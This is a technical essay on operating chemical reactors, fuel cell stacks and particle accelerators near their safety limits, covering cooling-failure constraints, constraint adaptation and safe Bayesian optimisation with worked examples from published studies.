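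A slow reaction is the dangerous case here because more B accumulates before it reacts. A reactor that runs too cold has the same problem. In the butanol experiments, the rate constant at 65 °C was about a third lower than at 70 °C, so a feed profile designed for 70 °C would leave more unreacted butanol in the reactor at 65 °C.

### Assumptions behind the limit

The formula is conservative in assuming that no heat escapes from the vessel and that the scarcer reactant reacts completely. Other assumptions can make the calculated temperature too low.

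One assumption is that the feed stops as soon as the cooling fails. If the butanol pump ran for another ten minutes at its full rate of 0.1 litres an hour, just after Tcf had reached the limit, it would add about 0.18 moles and raise Tcf by roughly 10 degrees, twice the back-off. A power cut might well stop the pump along with the coolant, but a dosing valve can stick open. A plant that runs on this constraint therefore needs an interlock that reliably cuts off the feed. The 62 degrees in the experiment do not cover a cooling failure in which the feed keeps running.

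The formula also includes the heat of only one reaction. Engineers can set Tmax below the temperature at which a dangerous second reaction starts, but only if they know about that reaction. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the recipe used at T2 Laboratories had a second heat-producing reaction above 390 °F (199 °C), only slightly hotter than normal production. The company had not recognised the hazard, despite several near misses, and was making its 175th batch when the cooling failed. A correct Tmax would have left room for only a small temperature rise after a failure, so the operators could have let only a little unreacted material accumulate.

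An optimiser can choose bad settings if its model omits a reaction, even when the model fits the available data. Aboelnour, Bouaswaig and Engell, in *Batch-to-batch optimization of an industrial reactor using modifier adaptation*, simulated a reactor based on a process at the chemical company BASF. The simulated plant had three reactions, while the optimiser's model had two. They fitted the model at a safe setting, where it reproduced the plant well. At the settings the optimiser then chose, the plant ran unsafely and its product was outside specification. The optimiser had moved away from the conditions where they had checked the model, as it usually will if the current settings are cautious.

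Finally, the calculation needs the amount of unreacted material. A thermometer can measure Tcf only if the cooling actually fails, so Ubrich and colleagues calculated it from the measured conversion and the heat of reaction. They used a heat of reaction of 60,000 joules per mole for the butanol experiment and 62,500 in later work. That correction alone raises a calculated Tcf of 127 °C by more than 2 degrees, using up almost half the back-off.

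The later work, *The Use of On-line Calorimetry in the Optimisation of Isothermal Semi-Batch Reactors*, removes the need to know the reaction rate. A computer uses the heat released to estimate how much butanol has reacted. Every eight seconds it recalculates Tcf and runs the pump only if Tcf is at least 1 degree below the limit. The method converted 20 per cent more than the fastest safe constant feed.

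For industrial reactors, however, Ubrich and colleagues expect errors of about 10 per cent in such heat measurements. If the computer overestimated the heat released by that much when half of the 4 moles had reacted, its estimate of the unreacted butanol would be about 0.2 moles too low, and its estimate of Tcf would be 8 to 9 degrees too low. A back-off of 1 degree would be far too small to cover that error, and they advise allowing for such errors.

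### Industrial reactors and predictive control

Abel, Helbig and colleagues (2000) minimised the batch time of a strongly exothermic polymerisation in an industrial reactor, subject to a cooling-failure limit, in *Productivity optimization of an industrial semi-batch polymerization reactor under safety constraints*. The time saved depended on how they wrote the safety constraint.

In the butanol reaction, the way a plant writes the safety limit can change how much unreacted butanol it may hold. At 70 °C, a limit of 132 °C on Tcf permits about 0.6 moles of unreacted butanol at the start and about 1 mole when the vessel is full. If the plant wrote the same limit as one fixed amount, it would have to use 0.6 moles throughout. Both versions protect against the same failure, but the fixed amount would add no safety at the start of the batch and would lose about 40 per cent of the permitted accumulation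 by the end.

Later work includes the limit in predictive control, in which a computer plans the next stretch of the batch, carries out the first step, then plans again using new measurements. In *Optimizing Adaptive Calorimetric Model Predictive Control of a Benchmark Semi-Batch Reaction Process* (2002), Cruse, Marquardt and colleagues tested this on a simulated reactor based on several production processes at the chemical company Bayer. The reactor runs at 70 °C, receives 5 tonnes of feed, and must stay below 85 °C if the cooling fails. The controller plans 24 minutes ahead and updates the plan every two minutes.

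With the feed limited to 1,000 kilograms an hour, the pump limit determined the feed rate at first, and the cooling-failure limit determined it later. When Cruse and colleagues doubled the permitted feed, the process reached its cooling capacity shortly after feeding began, so a larger pump helped only until then. They also found that errors in the estimated heat of reaction add up over the batch and distort the predicted failure temperature. Because the cooling-failure limit determines the feed rate for much of the batch, these errors directly affect the rate chosen.

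Some reactors have separate limits on the actual temperature and on the temperature they would reach if cooling failed. *On the Practical Design of Tube-Enhanced Multi-Stage Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2022) gives a polymerisation example from BASF, in which the range for the actual temperature protects product quality and the limit for a cooling failure protects the plant.

Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, simulated a polymerisation reactor with both kinds of limit. Their controller learns a surrogate model from each batch and uses chance constraints, which cap the predicted probability of crossing a limit. By the eighth round of learning, it made 17 times as much product as in the first batch. The first batch was a weak baseline, but the controller also performed about as well as one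 that had the correct model from the start. When set to maximise product, it held the reactor at the top of the permitted temperature range, 2 °C above the setpoint. It left almost no margin on the quality limit, and the allowance for a cooling failure depended on the separate limit on the failure temperature.

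## A fuel cell stack run at its voltage and fuel limits

The temperature after a cooling failure is calculated from a model, so an error in the model changes a reactor's actual margin. In a fuel cell, an instrument can measure the voltage directly. An optimiser can use the measurements to correct its model and hold the cells exactly at the voltage limit, which also removes any margin that the model's errors had left by accident.

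A solid oxide fuel cell turns fuel into electricity without burning it. Hydrogen flows over one side of a thin ceramic layer and air over the other. At 650 to 850 °C, oxygen from the air passes through the ceramic as charged ions and reacts with the hydrogen. This reaction drives a current through an external circuit. One cell delivers less than about a volt under load, so manufacturers connect many cells in series to form a stack.

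### What the two limits protect

In *Experimental real-time optimization of a solid oxide fuel cell stack via constraint adaptation* (2012), Bunin, Wuillemin and colleagues ran a six-cell stack in a furnace at 775 °C. Their optimiser set the hydrogen flow, oxygen flow and current to meet a power demand as efficiently as possible.

Fuel utilisation, the share of the hydrogen that reacts, could not exceed 75 per cent. Above that, parts of a cell can run out of fuel, and the nickel in the fuel-side electrode oxidises. The cell voltage had to be at least 0.75 volts. Lower voltages come with internal losses that harm the stack, and other low-voltage processes may speed up its ageing.

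Bunin and colleagues call both limits conservative, so some allowance remains between each limit and serious damage. In the simulation study *Two-Layered Real-Time Optimization of a Solid Oxide Fuel Cell Stack*, Bunin, François and Bonvin write that violations lasting only seconds can significantly shorten a cell's life. An operator may not notice the harm until much later, when the stack wears out early.

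The formulas in the 2012 paper reduce the efficiency η to

η = νU/1.40

where ν is the fuel utilisation and U the cell voltage. At 1.40 volts, a cell would turn all the energy of the reacting hydrogen into electricity. (This uses the paper's heating value for hydrogen. The usual value gives 1.25 volts and efficiencies about 12 per cent higher.)

Efficiency therefore rises with utilisation, so keeping a margin below the utilisation limit lowers efficiency. The stack started at 20 amperes, with a hydrogen flow that implies a utilisation of about 56 per cent. Raising utilisation to 75 per cent at the same voltage would increase efficiency by about a third.

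The power demand determines which limit stops the optimiser. More power requires more current, which lowers the voltage. Extra hydrogen supports the voltage, but more of it leaves the stack unused. At low demand, the stack can run at 75 per cent utilisation while the voltage stays above its 0.75-volt limit. At high demand, the voltage falls to that limit before utilisation reaches 75 per cent, so utilisation has to be lower.

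### Correcting the model at each iteration

With a perfect model, the optimiser could calculate the best settings once. But the model's predicted voltage diverged from the measured voltage as the current increased, particularly between 18 and 25 amperes, where the stack ran for much of the experiment.

Real-time optimisation handles such errors by repeating the calculation with new measurements while the equipment runs. The most common version uses the measurements to re-estimate the model's parameters, which may not help if the equations are wrong. Constraint adaptation keeps the same equations and parameters, and assumes that the optimum lies on a set of active constraints. It measures how far each constrained quantity is from its predicted value and adds the difference to the prediction.

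At iteration k, the optimiser looks for the most efficient settings x for which

U_model(x) + εₖ₋₁ ≥ 0.75

It applies these settings, xₖ, waits for the stack to settle, and updates the correction ε:

εₖ = (1 − K) εₖ₋₁ + K [U_measured(xₖ) − U_model(xₖ)]

The filter value K, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the newly measured gap enters the correction. Power has a correction of the same form, but utilisation needs no correction because the current and the hydrogen flow determine it exactly.

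The power demand on the whole stack was 90 watts (0.30 watts per square centimetre of cell) for 90 minutes, 114 watts (0.38 per square centimetre) for the next 90, and then 90 watts again. The optimiser ran every 30 minutes, the time the stack needed to reach a steady temperature.

Suppose the voltage correction has settled at −0.01 volts when the demand rises, and the model overestimates the voltage by 0.04 volts at the higher current. These two values are invented, but the limit, the timing and a K of 0.7 come from the experiment.

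- In the first iteration, the optimiser aims for a predicted voltage of 0.76, since 0.76 − 0.01 = 0.75. The real voltage is 0.72, which violates the limit. The new correction is 0.3 × (−0.01) + 0.7 × (−0.04) = −0.031.
- In the second iteration, half an hour later, the optimiser aims for 0.781 and the stack delivers 0.741. The correction becomes 0.3 × (−0.031) + 0.7 × (−0.04) = −0.0373.

A third iteration would bring the voltage to about 0.747 volts before the demand dropped. The stack would have been below its limit for the full 90 minutes. With K = 1, it would have reached 0.75 volts at the second iteration if the model's error stayed the same.

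### What happened when the demand rose

The real stack behaved similarly. The utilisation limit was active at the lower power demand, and the voltage limit became active at the higher one. The stack violated the voltage limit at first because the optimiser was still using corrections learned at lower power. Bunin and colleagues found that a K of 0.4 left a clear offset from the target even after two iterations, while a K of 1 gave the fastest response but made the stack oscillate around the target. With such slow updates, they saw no ready way to prevent the first violation except by deliberately backing off from the limit.

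Half an hour between optimiser runs is a very long time when violating a limit for seconds can be harmful, so Bunin and colleagues also ran the optimiser every 10 seconds. Voltage responds to a change in current in under a second, and only the temperature takes half an hour, so they treated temperature as a slow drift. For an hour the demand changed at random every five minutes, and in a final stretch they manually pushed for maximum power. The voltage reached its limit without the earlier violations, though the stack could not follow very large jumps in demand.

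The utilisation limit caused less trouble, but small fluctuations in the hydrogen flow occasionally pushed the stack over it. An exact formula for utilisation does not prevent this if the valve delivers slightly less hydrogen than the optimiser specified.

If the current was about 18 amperes at the lower demand, the voltage was about 0.83 volts and the formula gives an efficiency of about 45 per cent. At the higher demand, the voltage was 0.75 volts and utilisation was at most 75 per cent, so the efficiency cannot have exceeded about 40 per cent.

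The optimiser also immediately raised the ratio of air to fuel to its maximum. The blower that moves the air uses electricity, but the objective did not include this. The constraints on power demand, air ratio and either voltage or utilisation were all active. These three constraints determined the three settings, so the optimum was a corner.

### Commercial fuel cells

In *Enforcing optimal operation in solid-oxide fuel-cell systems*, Ferreira, Wuillemin and colleagues (2019) applied constraint adaptation to a commercial system and reached an electrical efficiency of 65 per cent. They report that the method kept the system at its best efficiency despite disturbances by tracking the active constraints. Marchetti, de Avila Ferreira and colleagues (2020) give the details in *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme*.

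The BlueGEN system has 70 cells and runs on natural gas. The optimiser controlled the current and the flows of fuel, air and cooling air. Fuel utilisation could not exceed 80 per cent, cell voltage could not fall below 0.76 volts, and temperatures and flows were also limited. The optimiser ran every five minutes without advance information about demand, which rose every two hours.

| Power demand | Active constraints, besides the demand itself | Efficiency after two hours |
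|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kW | temperature of the air entering the stack, air flow, cooling-air flow | 64% |
| 1.25 kW | fuel utilisation, air ratio, cooling-air flow | 62% |
| 1.5 kW | fuel utilisation, temperature of the air leaving the stack, cooling-air flow | 61% |

Before the optimiser started, the system was producing 1 kilowatt at about 55 per cent efficiency. Half an hour later, its efficiency had reached 64.5 per cent. Each row has four active constraints for four settings, so the limits alone again fixed the operating point, but which limits were active changed with the demand. The thesis *Real-Time Optimization of Solid Oxide Fuel Cell Systems*, which covers both BlueGEN and a six-cell system, claims only that the method avoids large violations.

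Wang, Boltze and Van herle (2025) describe a more recent test in *Safe and Optimal Operation of Commercial μ-CHP SOFC System Under Real-World Condition*. They used another manufacturer's system, with limits of 79 per cent utilisation and 42 volts for the whole stack. They deducted the blowers' electricity from the output, and the optimiser turned one air blower down to its minimum. Efficiency rose from 33 per cent to 35.7 per cent at 840 watts, with no violations. Later, with demand steady at 800 watts, the stack slowly cooled and its voltage fell to 42 volts. The optimiser then fed in more gas to hold the voltage there, and utilisation dropped below its limit, so the active constraint changed from utilisation to voltage.

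Marchetti and colleagues explain that a crude model is good enough for this because it only has to identify which limits should be active. Constraint adaptation works like a feedback controller with integral action, which keeps adjusting until the measured value matches the limit.

The method is less suitable when the objective peaks before any limit. Marchetti and colleagues also optimised the flight path of a power-generating kite, where the only limit was a minimum height. Wind is weaker near the ground, so flying lower had no benefit and the limit was never active. Measuring the constraint would not have helped them find the best path. They had to measure how the pull on the line changed with the path, and they raised the pull from about 80 to 135 kilograms.

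### Accurate tracking removes accidental margin

A model that overestimates the voltage causes violations. Bunin and colleagues also mention the opposite error, in which the model underestimates the voltage and the optimiser stops early, leaving unintended margin, because the model wrongly predicts that a constraint is active.

Suppose the model's voltage is 0.04 volts too low and the correction starts at zero. The optimiser sets the predicted voltage to 0.75 volts, but the stack runs at 0.79. With K = 0.7, the next iteration lowers the real voltage to 0.762, and the following one to 0.7536. Each iteration removes 70 per cent of the remaining margin. The equation corrects the model's voltage in the same way whether it is too low or too high, so the measurements that end a violation also remove accidental margin.

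Bonvin (2016), in *Real-Time Optimization*, describes a similar approach that works from batch to batch, in a one-tonne industrial polymerisation reactor with a risk of runaway. Operators normally kept the reactor at a constant temperature. The new strategy let the temperature rise late in each batch and used the previous batch's final temperature to decide when to start the rise, aiming to finish exactly at the maximum temperature. The first three batches took 78, 72 and 65 per cent of the usual time.

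Engineers have good reason to prefer this to a pessimistic model. Nobody chose the margin that the model's error left or knew how large it was, and if the model had been optimistic instead, the stack would have violated its limit. Once engineers know where the limit is, they can decide how much margin to keep. The danger is that they remove the accidental margin without replacing it. That margin had also protected the stack from problems that the measurement does not detect.

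One such problem is a disturbance between updates. In a simulation by Bunin and colleagues, a stack was running at its voltage limit of 0.70 when the fuel entering it became 10 degrees colder for two minutes. With updates every 20 minutes, the stack violated the limit and the optimiser did not respond. A controller acting every four seconds corrected the voltage immediately. When the demand changed, this controller also tightened the voltage constraint and then relaxed it over about a minute, which restored some margin while the model was least reliable.

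Faster updates cannot correct a problem that the instruments do not detect. BlueGEN's instruments measure the voltage of the whole stack. If 69 of its cells run at 0.763 volts and one weak cell runs at 0.60, the average is still just above the limit of 0.76. Fuel utilisation is also averaged over the stack, but fuel starvation is local. When the optimiser holds both averages at their limits, the weakest cell has only the allowance that engineers built into those limits.

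### Slow degradation

None of these experiments measured how the settings affected stack life. The BlueGEN test lasted about six hours and the fast test on the six-cell stack lasted about one hour. Both were far too short to show whether running at the limits wears a stack out sooner.

Bunin and colleagues treat degradation mainly as a drift to correct. In their simulation, the metal plates that connect the cells gradually deteriorated. With fixed settings, the voltage fell below its limit after about 40 hours. With hourly adaptation, the optimiser followed the drift and kept the stack at the limit.

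Ferreira and colleagues write that their method handles such drifts "without compromising on efficiency". They presumably mean the best efficiency that the aged stack still allows. If the stack needs more hydrogen to hold 0.75 volts at the same power, utilisation falls, and efficiency falls with it.

All the objectives include only efficiency and leave out degradation. The limits on voltage and utilisation are there partly to protect the stack's life, so wear influences the settings only at those limits. If wear increases gradually as the voltage falls, the extra wear within the limits is an unmeasured outcome, a consequence that matters but enters neither the objective nor any constraint. An objective that included lifetime could account for this wear, but someone would first have to run stacks long enough to learn how quickly they wear at different settings.

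The correction ε already contains some information about ageing. As the connecting plates deteriorate, the measured voltage falls further below the model's prediction, and ε becomes more negative. Engineers could plot ε over months to see how fast a stack is deteriorating, if they separated the effect of ageing from the effects of temperature and demand.

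## A proton accelerator tuned under beam-loss limits

The fuel cell optimiser corrected its voltage error after the stack had crossed the limit. Operators of a high-power particle accelerator want to avoid crossing a limit even once, because that can shut the machine down. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) used two machines at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland to test a search method that tries a setting only if its model predicts that it will stay within every limit.

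### How lost beam limits the current

An accelerator speeds up charged particles with electric fields and uses magnets to steer and focus them along a pipe. Particles that stray and hit the surrounding metal are called beam loss. *Bayesian optimization algorithms for accelerator physics* (Roussel, Edelen and colleagues, 2024) lists the consequences as downtime, radiation and worn or damaged hardware. Even the thin outer edge of a powerful beam can damage equipment. Stray protons also break up atomic nuclei in the metal and leave it radioactive. This activation persists after the beam is off, so technicians may have to wait before repairing a part.

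The institute's High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) accelerates protons to 590 million electronvolts. When Kirschner and colleagues wrote, it ran at about 2.2 milliamperes, with an average beam power of about 1.3 megawatts. The protons hit graphite targets to make pions and muons, and most of the remaining beam goes on to make neutrons. *Probing the losses for a high power beam* (2022) gives the highest power reached as 1.42 megawatts and describes a section of beamline with losses below 1 watt per metre, or less than a millionth of the beam's power per metre.

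Two cyclotrons do most of the acceleration. The protons spiral outwards in a cyclotron, gaining energy on each turn, until a thin electrode at the outer edge separates the last turn from the one before and guides it out. Protons repel each other, so a denser beam has a wider spread of energies. This spread creates tails in the beam that partly fill the gap between the last two turns, and some of the protons in the tails hit the hardware.

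Losses at this exit and in the beamline after it limit HIPA's performance. A higher current would produce more muons and neutrons but also more loss, so the operators can raise the current only until they reach a loss limit.

Monitors along the machine measure the losses, and an interlock stops the beam when a signal crosses its limit. This protects the hardware, but restarting takes time. Some signals also have a lower warning limit, which they can cross without stopping the beam.

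### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Kirschner and colleagues wrote each limit as a constraint gᵢ(x) ≤ 0, where x is the setting of the magnets and

gᵢ(x) = (signalᵢ(x) − limitᵢ)/limitᵢ

A signal at 80 per cent of its limit gives −0.2, and a signal at its limit gives zero. This puts temperatures, currents and loss readings on one scale. HIPA had 224 such constraints. Where a signal had a warning limit, the formula used that instead of the interlock limit.

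The search fits a Gaussian process to the objective and another to each constraint. For a setting nobody has tried, the model of constraint i gives a mean prediction mᵢ(x) and a standard deviation σᵢ(x). Their sum, with a factor b on the uncertainty, is the upper confidence bound:

Uᵢ(x) = mᵢ(x) + b σᵢ(x)

The search may try x only if x belongs to the safe set, which contains the settings for which

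Uᵢ(x) ≤ −τ for every i.

The parameter τ is a fixed back-off. Kirschner and colleagues recommend setting it to 0.1, which keeps the bound 10 per cent below the limit, and they set b to 1.

Suppose the model predicts that a signal will reach 75 per cent of its limit, so that m = −0.25. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the bound is −0.15 and the search can try the setting. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the bound rises to −0.05 and the search cannot try it, although the expected loss is the same.

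The model starts with a prediction of zero and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, so every untried setting counts as unsafe. The operators therefore have to supply a first setting they know is safe. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty nearby, and the safe set grows outwards from there.

With 16 magnets, the space of settings is too large to search all at once. The main version of the method, which Kirschner and colleagues call A-LineBO-loc, first estimates the direction of steepest improvement from two trials per magnet close to the best setting so far. It then makes ten trials along a line in that direction and repeats the procedure from the best point found. Another version, C-LineBO-loc, skips the direction estimate and varies one magnet at a time.

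The search chooses the safe setting with the best optimistic prediction for the objective. If a more promising setting lies outside the safe set, the search may measure at the nearest point on the set's edge to test whether the set can be expanded. Like BE-CBO, the search for mechanical designs, it works near the boundary when good settings lie there, but it approaches from the safe side, with instruments that measure the remaining margin.

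The two "loc" versions also limit each step to a tenth of the allowed range. The feedback systems that stabilise HIPA's beam may not be able to follow an abrupt change. Runs without the limit also took about 1.5 times as long, because these systems needed longer to settle after each large step.

The back-off τ adds a margin below the warning limits. If a monitor warns at 80 units and trips the machine at 100, a τ of 0.1 keeps the model's upper bound at or below 72.

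### Two experiments at HIPA

At HIPA the search minimised a weighted sum of about 60 loss signals. The weights allowed for the uneven spacing of the monitors and for the weaker activation that low-energy protons cause. The search adjusted the strengths of focusing magnets in the line leading to the first cyclotron. Shaping the beam well there reduces its tails, and therefore its losses, in the rest of the machine.

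Kirschner and colleagues began at 100 microamperes, where losses are further below their limits than at the production current of about 1,930 microamperes. They detuned five magnets to leave room for improvement. They then moved to the production current and tuned 16 magnets, starting from the normal settings because detuning the magnets at full current could have been dangerous.

They compared the safe versions with three methods that ignore the limits: CMA-ES, the evolutionary search from the mechanical design study; Nelder-Mead, which moves a small cluster of trial points towards better results; and Bayesian optimisation without constraints.

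| Beam current | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 µA, 5 magnets | Nelder-Mead | violations at steps 2 to 4, interlock at step 12 |
| | Bayesian optimisation without constraints | interlock at step 19 |
| | CMA-ES | violation at step 12, no interlock |
| | safe versions | no interlocks |
| about 1,930 µA, 16 magnets | CMA-ES | interlock, ending the run after 50 steps |
| | C-LineBO-loc | interlock, ending the run after 110 steps |
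| | A-LineBO-loc | two complete runs, no interlocks |

Violations could occur without triggering interlocks because some constraints used the warning limits. At low current, CMA-ES and the safe versions all reduced the weighted loss to about the same level, and A-LineBO-loc reached it fastest. Respecting the limits therefore did not worsen the final setting in this test.

The interlock at step 110 is harder to explain, because C-LineBO-loc was supposed to be safe. The high-current runs used an earlier configuration with τ = 0 and a single constraint, the largest of the 224 normalised signals. Kirschner and colleagues offer two possible explanations.

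One is that the merged constraint misled the model. Suppose that turning up a magnet lowers monitor A and raises monitor B:

| Change in the magnet | Monitor A | Monitor B | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.20 | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

After the first three trials, the merged signal seems to fall steadily, and a model that continues the trend predicts −0.30 for the fourth. The true value is +0.10, which violates the limit. A separate model of monitor B would have had the data to predict this. These numbers are invented, but a maximum over 224 signals can have a similar kink wherever one monitor replaces another as the highest. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel models such kinks poorly.

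The other explanation is noise in a monitor that was very close to its limit. The model predicts the average signal, while the interlock responds to the signal at each moment. If the average is −0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, about a quarter of readings will exceed the limit. At an average of −0.10, fewer than one in a thousand will.

As a remedy, they propose a larger τ and a shorter lengthscale, the distance over which the model expects results to stay similar. A shorter lengthscale makes the safe set grow in smaller steps. They had used more cautious settings of this kind in the low-current experiment but report no full-current run with them.

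A-LineBO-loc completed its two high-current runs with the same τ = 0 and merged constraint. This is weak evidence that it is safer than C-LineBO-loc, because even if half of all such runs caused an interlock, two runs would both finish without one a quarter of the time.

Interlocks also reduce the data available to the model. The protection system stops the beam before the control system records the measurement, so the optimiser can use the fact that the setting failed, but nobody knows how far the signal went over its limit.

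### Minimising losses and maximising pulse energy

Lower losses usually mean more margin, so HIPA's objective and its safety limits mostly agree. They can still conflict, because the objective is a sum over signals and each limit applies to a single monitor. Suppose, with equal weights and limits, that a new setting lowers ten signals by 2 percentage points of their limits each and raises an eleventh from 85 to 95 per cent. The total falls by 10 points, but the margin at the eleventh monitor shrinks from 15 points to 5. The separate constraints are there to keep any one signal from exceeding its limit.

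The experiments also held the beam current fixed. After tuning reduced the losses, operators could raise the current until losses reached a limit again. This would produce more muons and neutrons but use up the margin that the tuning created. An optimiser that controlled the current and maximised beam power would do this automatically.

The institute's other machine, SwissFEL, has an objective of that sort. It accelerates electrons to 6 billion electronvolts and sends them through undulators, long rows of magnets that make the electrons emit very short X-ray pulses. Researchers want as much energy in each pulse as possible, so the objective was pulse energy, and lower losses did not improve the score. Losses in the undulators can gradually demagnetise their permanent magnets, but the search accounted for this only through a constraint that combined the readings of 16 loss monitors.

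Kirschner and colleagues observed no losses in the experiment, so the best settings the search found had plenty of margin, at least by the monitors' readings. Losses did not reach a limit in this run, though maximising pulse energy could drive them to one on another day or with other settings. CMA-ES and the two safe versions they tested reached similar pulse energies. The version with the step limit caused fewer sudden drops, which helps when tuning happens during someone else's experiment.

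### Assumptions behind the safety guarantee

SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for safe Bayesian optimisation, is mathematically guaranteed to avoid unsafe settings with a probability the user chooses, provided that the true function stays within the model's confidence bounds. Whether it stays within them depends on the factor b. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue that users cannot know what b should be.

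One common formula for a valid factor is

b = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, R describes the size of the measurement noise, and γ measures how much the trials could reveal about the function. B is an upper bound on the function's norm, which grows with the function's height and roughness as measured by the chosen kernel. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive a value for B from ordinary engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases. As far as they could establish, every implementation of SafeOpt and its relatives had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. At HIPA the constant was 1. Even if the model is correct, a normally distributed value lies more than one standard deviation above the mean about 16 per cent of the time.

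To test the consequences, they generated a function with a norm of 10, for which the formula gives a factor above 10. They then ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times in each configuration.

| Choice of b | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| constant, b = 2 | 2,862 |
| formula, with the norm wrongly assumed to be 2.5 | 1,338 |
| formula, with the true norm | 0 |

With δ at 0.01, the guarantee would have allowed about 100. Assuming a very large norm does not solve the problem, because the confidence bounds become so wide that the safe set may never grow.

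In a separate check on 100 random functions, the true function went outside the bounds for b = 2 in about 27 per cent of data sets. The failure rate varied so much between functions that the bounds must have failed almost always for some and rarely for others, and a user with a new machine does not know which kind of function it has.

These rates cannot predict how often HIPA would trip. Fiedler and colleagues placed the safety threshold only slightly below the function's average, so a large share of the settings was unsafe. Kirschner and colleagues also had protections that do not depend on b: the warning limits, the step limit and, in the later configuration, τ. But these are engineering precautions, and they do not make the mathematical guarantee apply to a machine.

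People who use the method on accelerators had already conceded much of this. Kirschner and colleagues warned that no method can guarantee safety if the machine behaves in ways the algorithm's assumptions do not cover, and they advised having an expert look at plots of the predicted safe set before and during a run. Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System*, wrote that their guarantees hold only if the user knows the true hyperparameters, including the lengthscale. In theoretical work, Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, studied problems in which risk always rises with one setting, as toxicity often does with drug dose. Even with that knowledge, they assumed known bounds on the norms.

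A practical defence of the method is that HIPA's interlock stays in place throughout, so if the model is wrong, the likely result is a stopped beam and lost time. Fiedler and colleagues accept that constant factors have often worked in practice, and that other methods are suitable when a few failures are tolerable. Their objection applies to uses where a single violation is unacceptable, such as adjusting a medical treatment.

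For those uses they propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which bases safety on two quantities that engineers can interpret. One is the largest possible measurement error, E. The other is the steepest possible change in the signal, L, known as a Lipschitz bound. Written for a loss signal, the rule is that after a reading y, the search may move a distance d if

y + E + L d ≤ limit.

If a monitor reads 60 per cent of its limit with an error of at most 5 percentage points (E), and the signal can rise by at most 4 points for each per cent of a magnet's range (L), the search may move the magnet by up to 8.75 per cent of its range. The rule uses no confidence factor, and if E and L are correct, every trial is certain to be safe rather than safe with high probability.

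LoSBO replaces an assumption that almost nobody can check with one that some users can, but they must find L before the first trial, because measuring it would require trials that must themselves be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest using physical knowledge or detailed simulation. That may work for a vehicle's steering controller, but simulations of accelerators are often too inaccurate to predict where the beam will be lost.

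### Trials at SuperKEKB and Fermilab

Recent trials on accelerators have relied more on simple precautions than on the formal guarantee. Kato and Mitsuka (2025), in *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization*, tuned the injection of beam into SuperKEKB, an electron-positron collider in Japan. They wanted to keep as much of the injected beam as possible in the storage rings without a beam abort. Their tool searches a small region around the current setting rather than learning a safe set, because experience shows that a stable beam does not suddenly suffer large losses in that region. After 40 trials, it centres a new region on the best setting found, always within a range fixed in advance.

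The tool also moves the magnets gradually. In one test, it needed at least 14 steps to move the incoming beam across its vertical range of 0.02 millimetres. In late 2024 it improved injection efficiency by up to 32 per cent, well beyond the 8 to 10 per cent that Kato and Mitsuka attribute to possible fluctuations. They tuned only three settings, which they chose partly because the risk of damage was relatively low. Like LoSBO, the method assumes that losses change little over a short distance, but operators judge from experience how short that distance has to be.

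Another approach reduces the number of settings the search has to adjust. In *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering* (2026), a computer model of the beamline calculates the settings of the focusing magnets, and Bayesian optimisation adjusts only the steering magnets, which keep the beam from hitting the walls.

The Booster at Fermilab is a 50-year-old ring that accelerates protons to 8 billion electronvolts. In *Optimization of the Fermilab Booster Using a Hybrid Bayesian and RL Framework*, presented in May 2026, Kuklev, Eldred and colleagues first tried standard Bayesian optimisation with constraints, but it several times broke the limits on efficiency, the share of the beam that gets through, by a large amount. They rejected SafeOpt because it performed too poorly with many settings. Their own version avoids settings where the model is uncertain,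 stays near settings it has already tried and starts from pessimistic predictions.

These restrictions limited how much the search explored, so the team added a term that pulls it towards the constraint threshold wherever the model is confident, which they call "edge walking". The term is meant to help the search explore, but it penalises margin. On test problems it did not increase the number of violations. With 24 magnet settings, the team raised the beam from 50 to 75 and then 100 per cent of its normal intensity without an abort. A run with 48 settings improved transmission efficiency by 0.4 per cent. If 95 per cent of the beam had been transmitted before, a gain of 0.4 percentage points would have removed 8 per cent of the losses.

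The team also changed where the beam was lost. Monitors at some points on the ring were closer to their limits than others, and the ring has a section of collimators built to absorb stray protons. The team modelled the loss at each critical place separately, combined the predictions in one objective, and used it to move losses from three of those places to the collimators. The best gain in margin was 25 per cent, and efficiency did not fall. An earlier talk, *Fermilab Booster beam loss modelling and rebalancing using Bayesian methods* (2025), gives higher trip margins as the purpose of the rebalancing. A weighted total like HIPA's might have missed this improvement, because moving a loss can leave the total unchanged.

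Fermilab already has a use for any reduction in losses. Administrative loss limits largely determine the Booster's maximum power, and an upgrade called PIP-II will raise the number of protons per pulse by 40 per cent, from 4.8 to 6.7 trillion. To stay within the limits, the Booster has to halve the fraction of the beam it loses. That would cut the number of protons lost per pulse by only 30 per cent, and the upgraded Booster will also deliver more pulses per second.

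## An electron accelerator that trades energy against trips and radiation

The loss limits on the proton machines divide settings into permitted and forbidden ones. Jefferson Lab in Virginia uses a more gradual measure for its electron accelerator. Its staff estimate how often each part of the machine will shut down, and the estimate rises smoothly as they run that part harder. Minimising the total estimated shutdown rate therefore favours settings with some margin. However, the estimate doesn't cover radiation, which the laboratory did not measure continuously until recently.

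### Sharing the energy among 200 cavities

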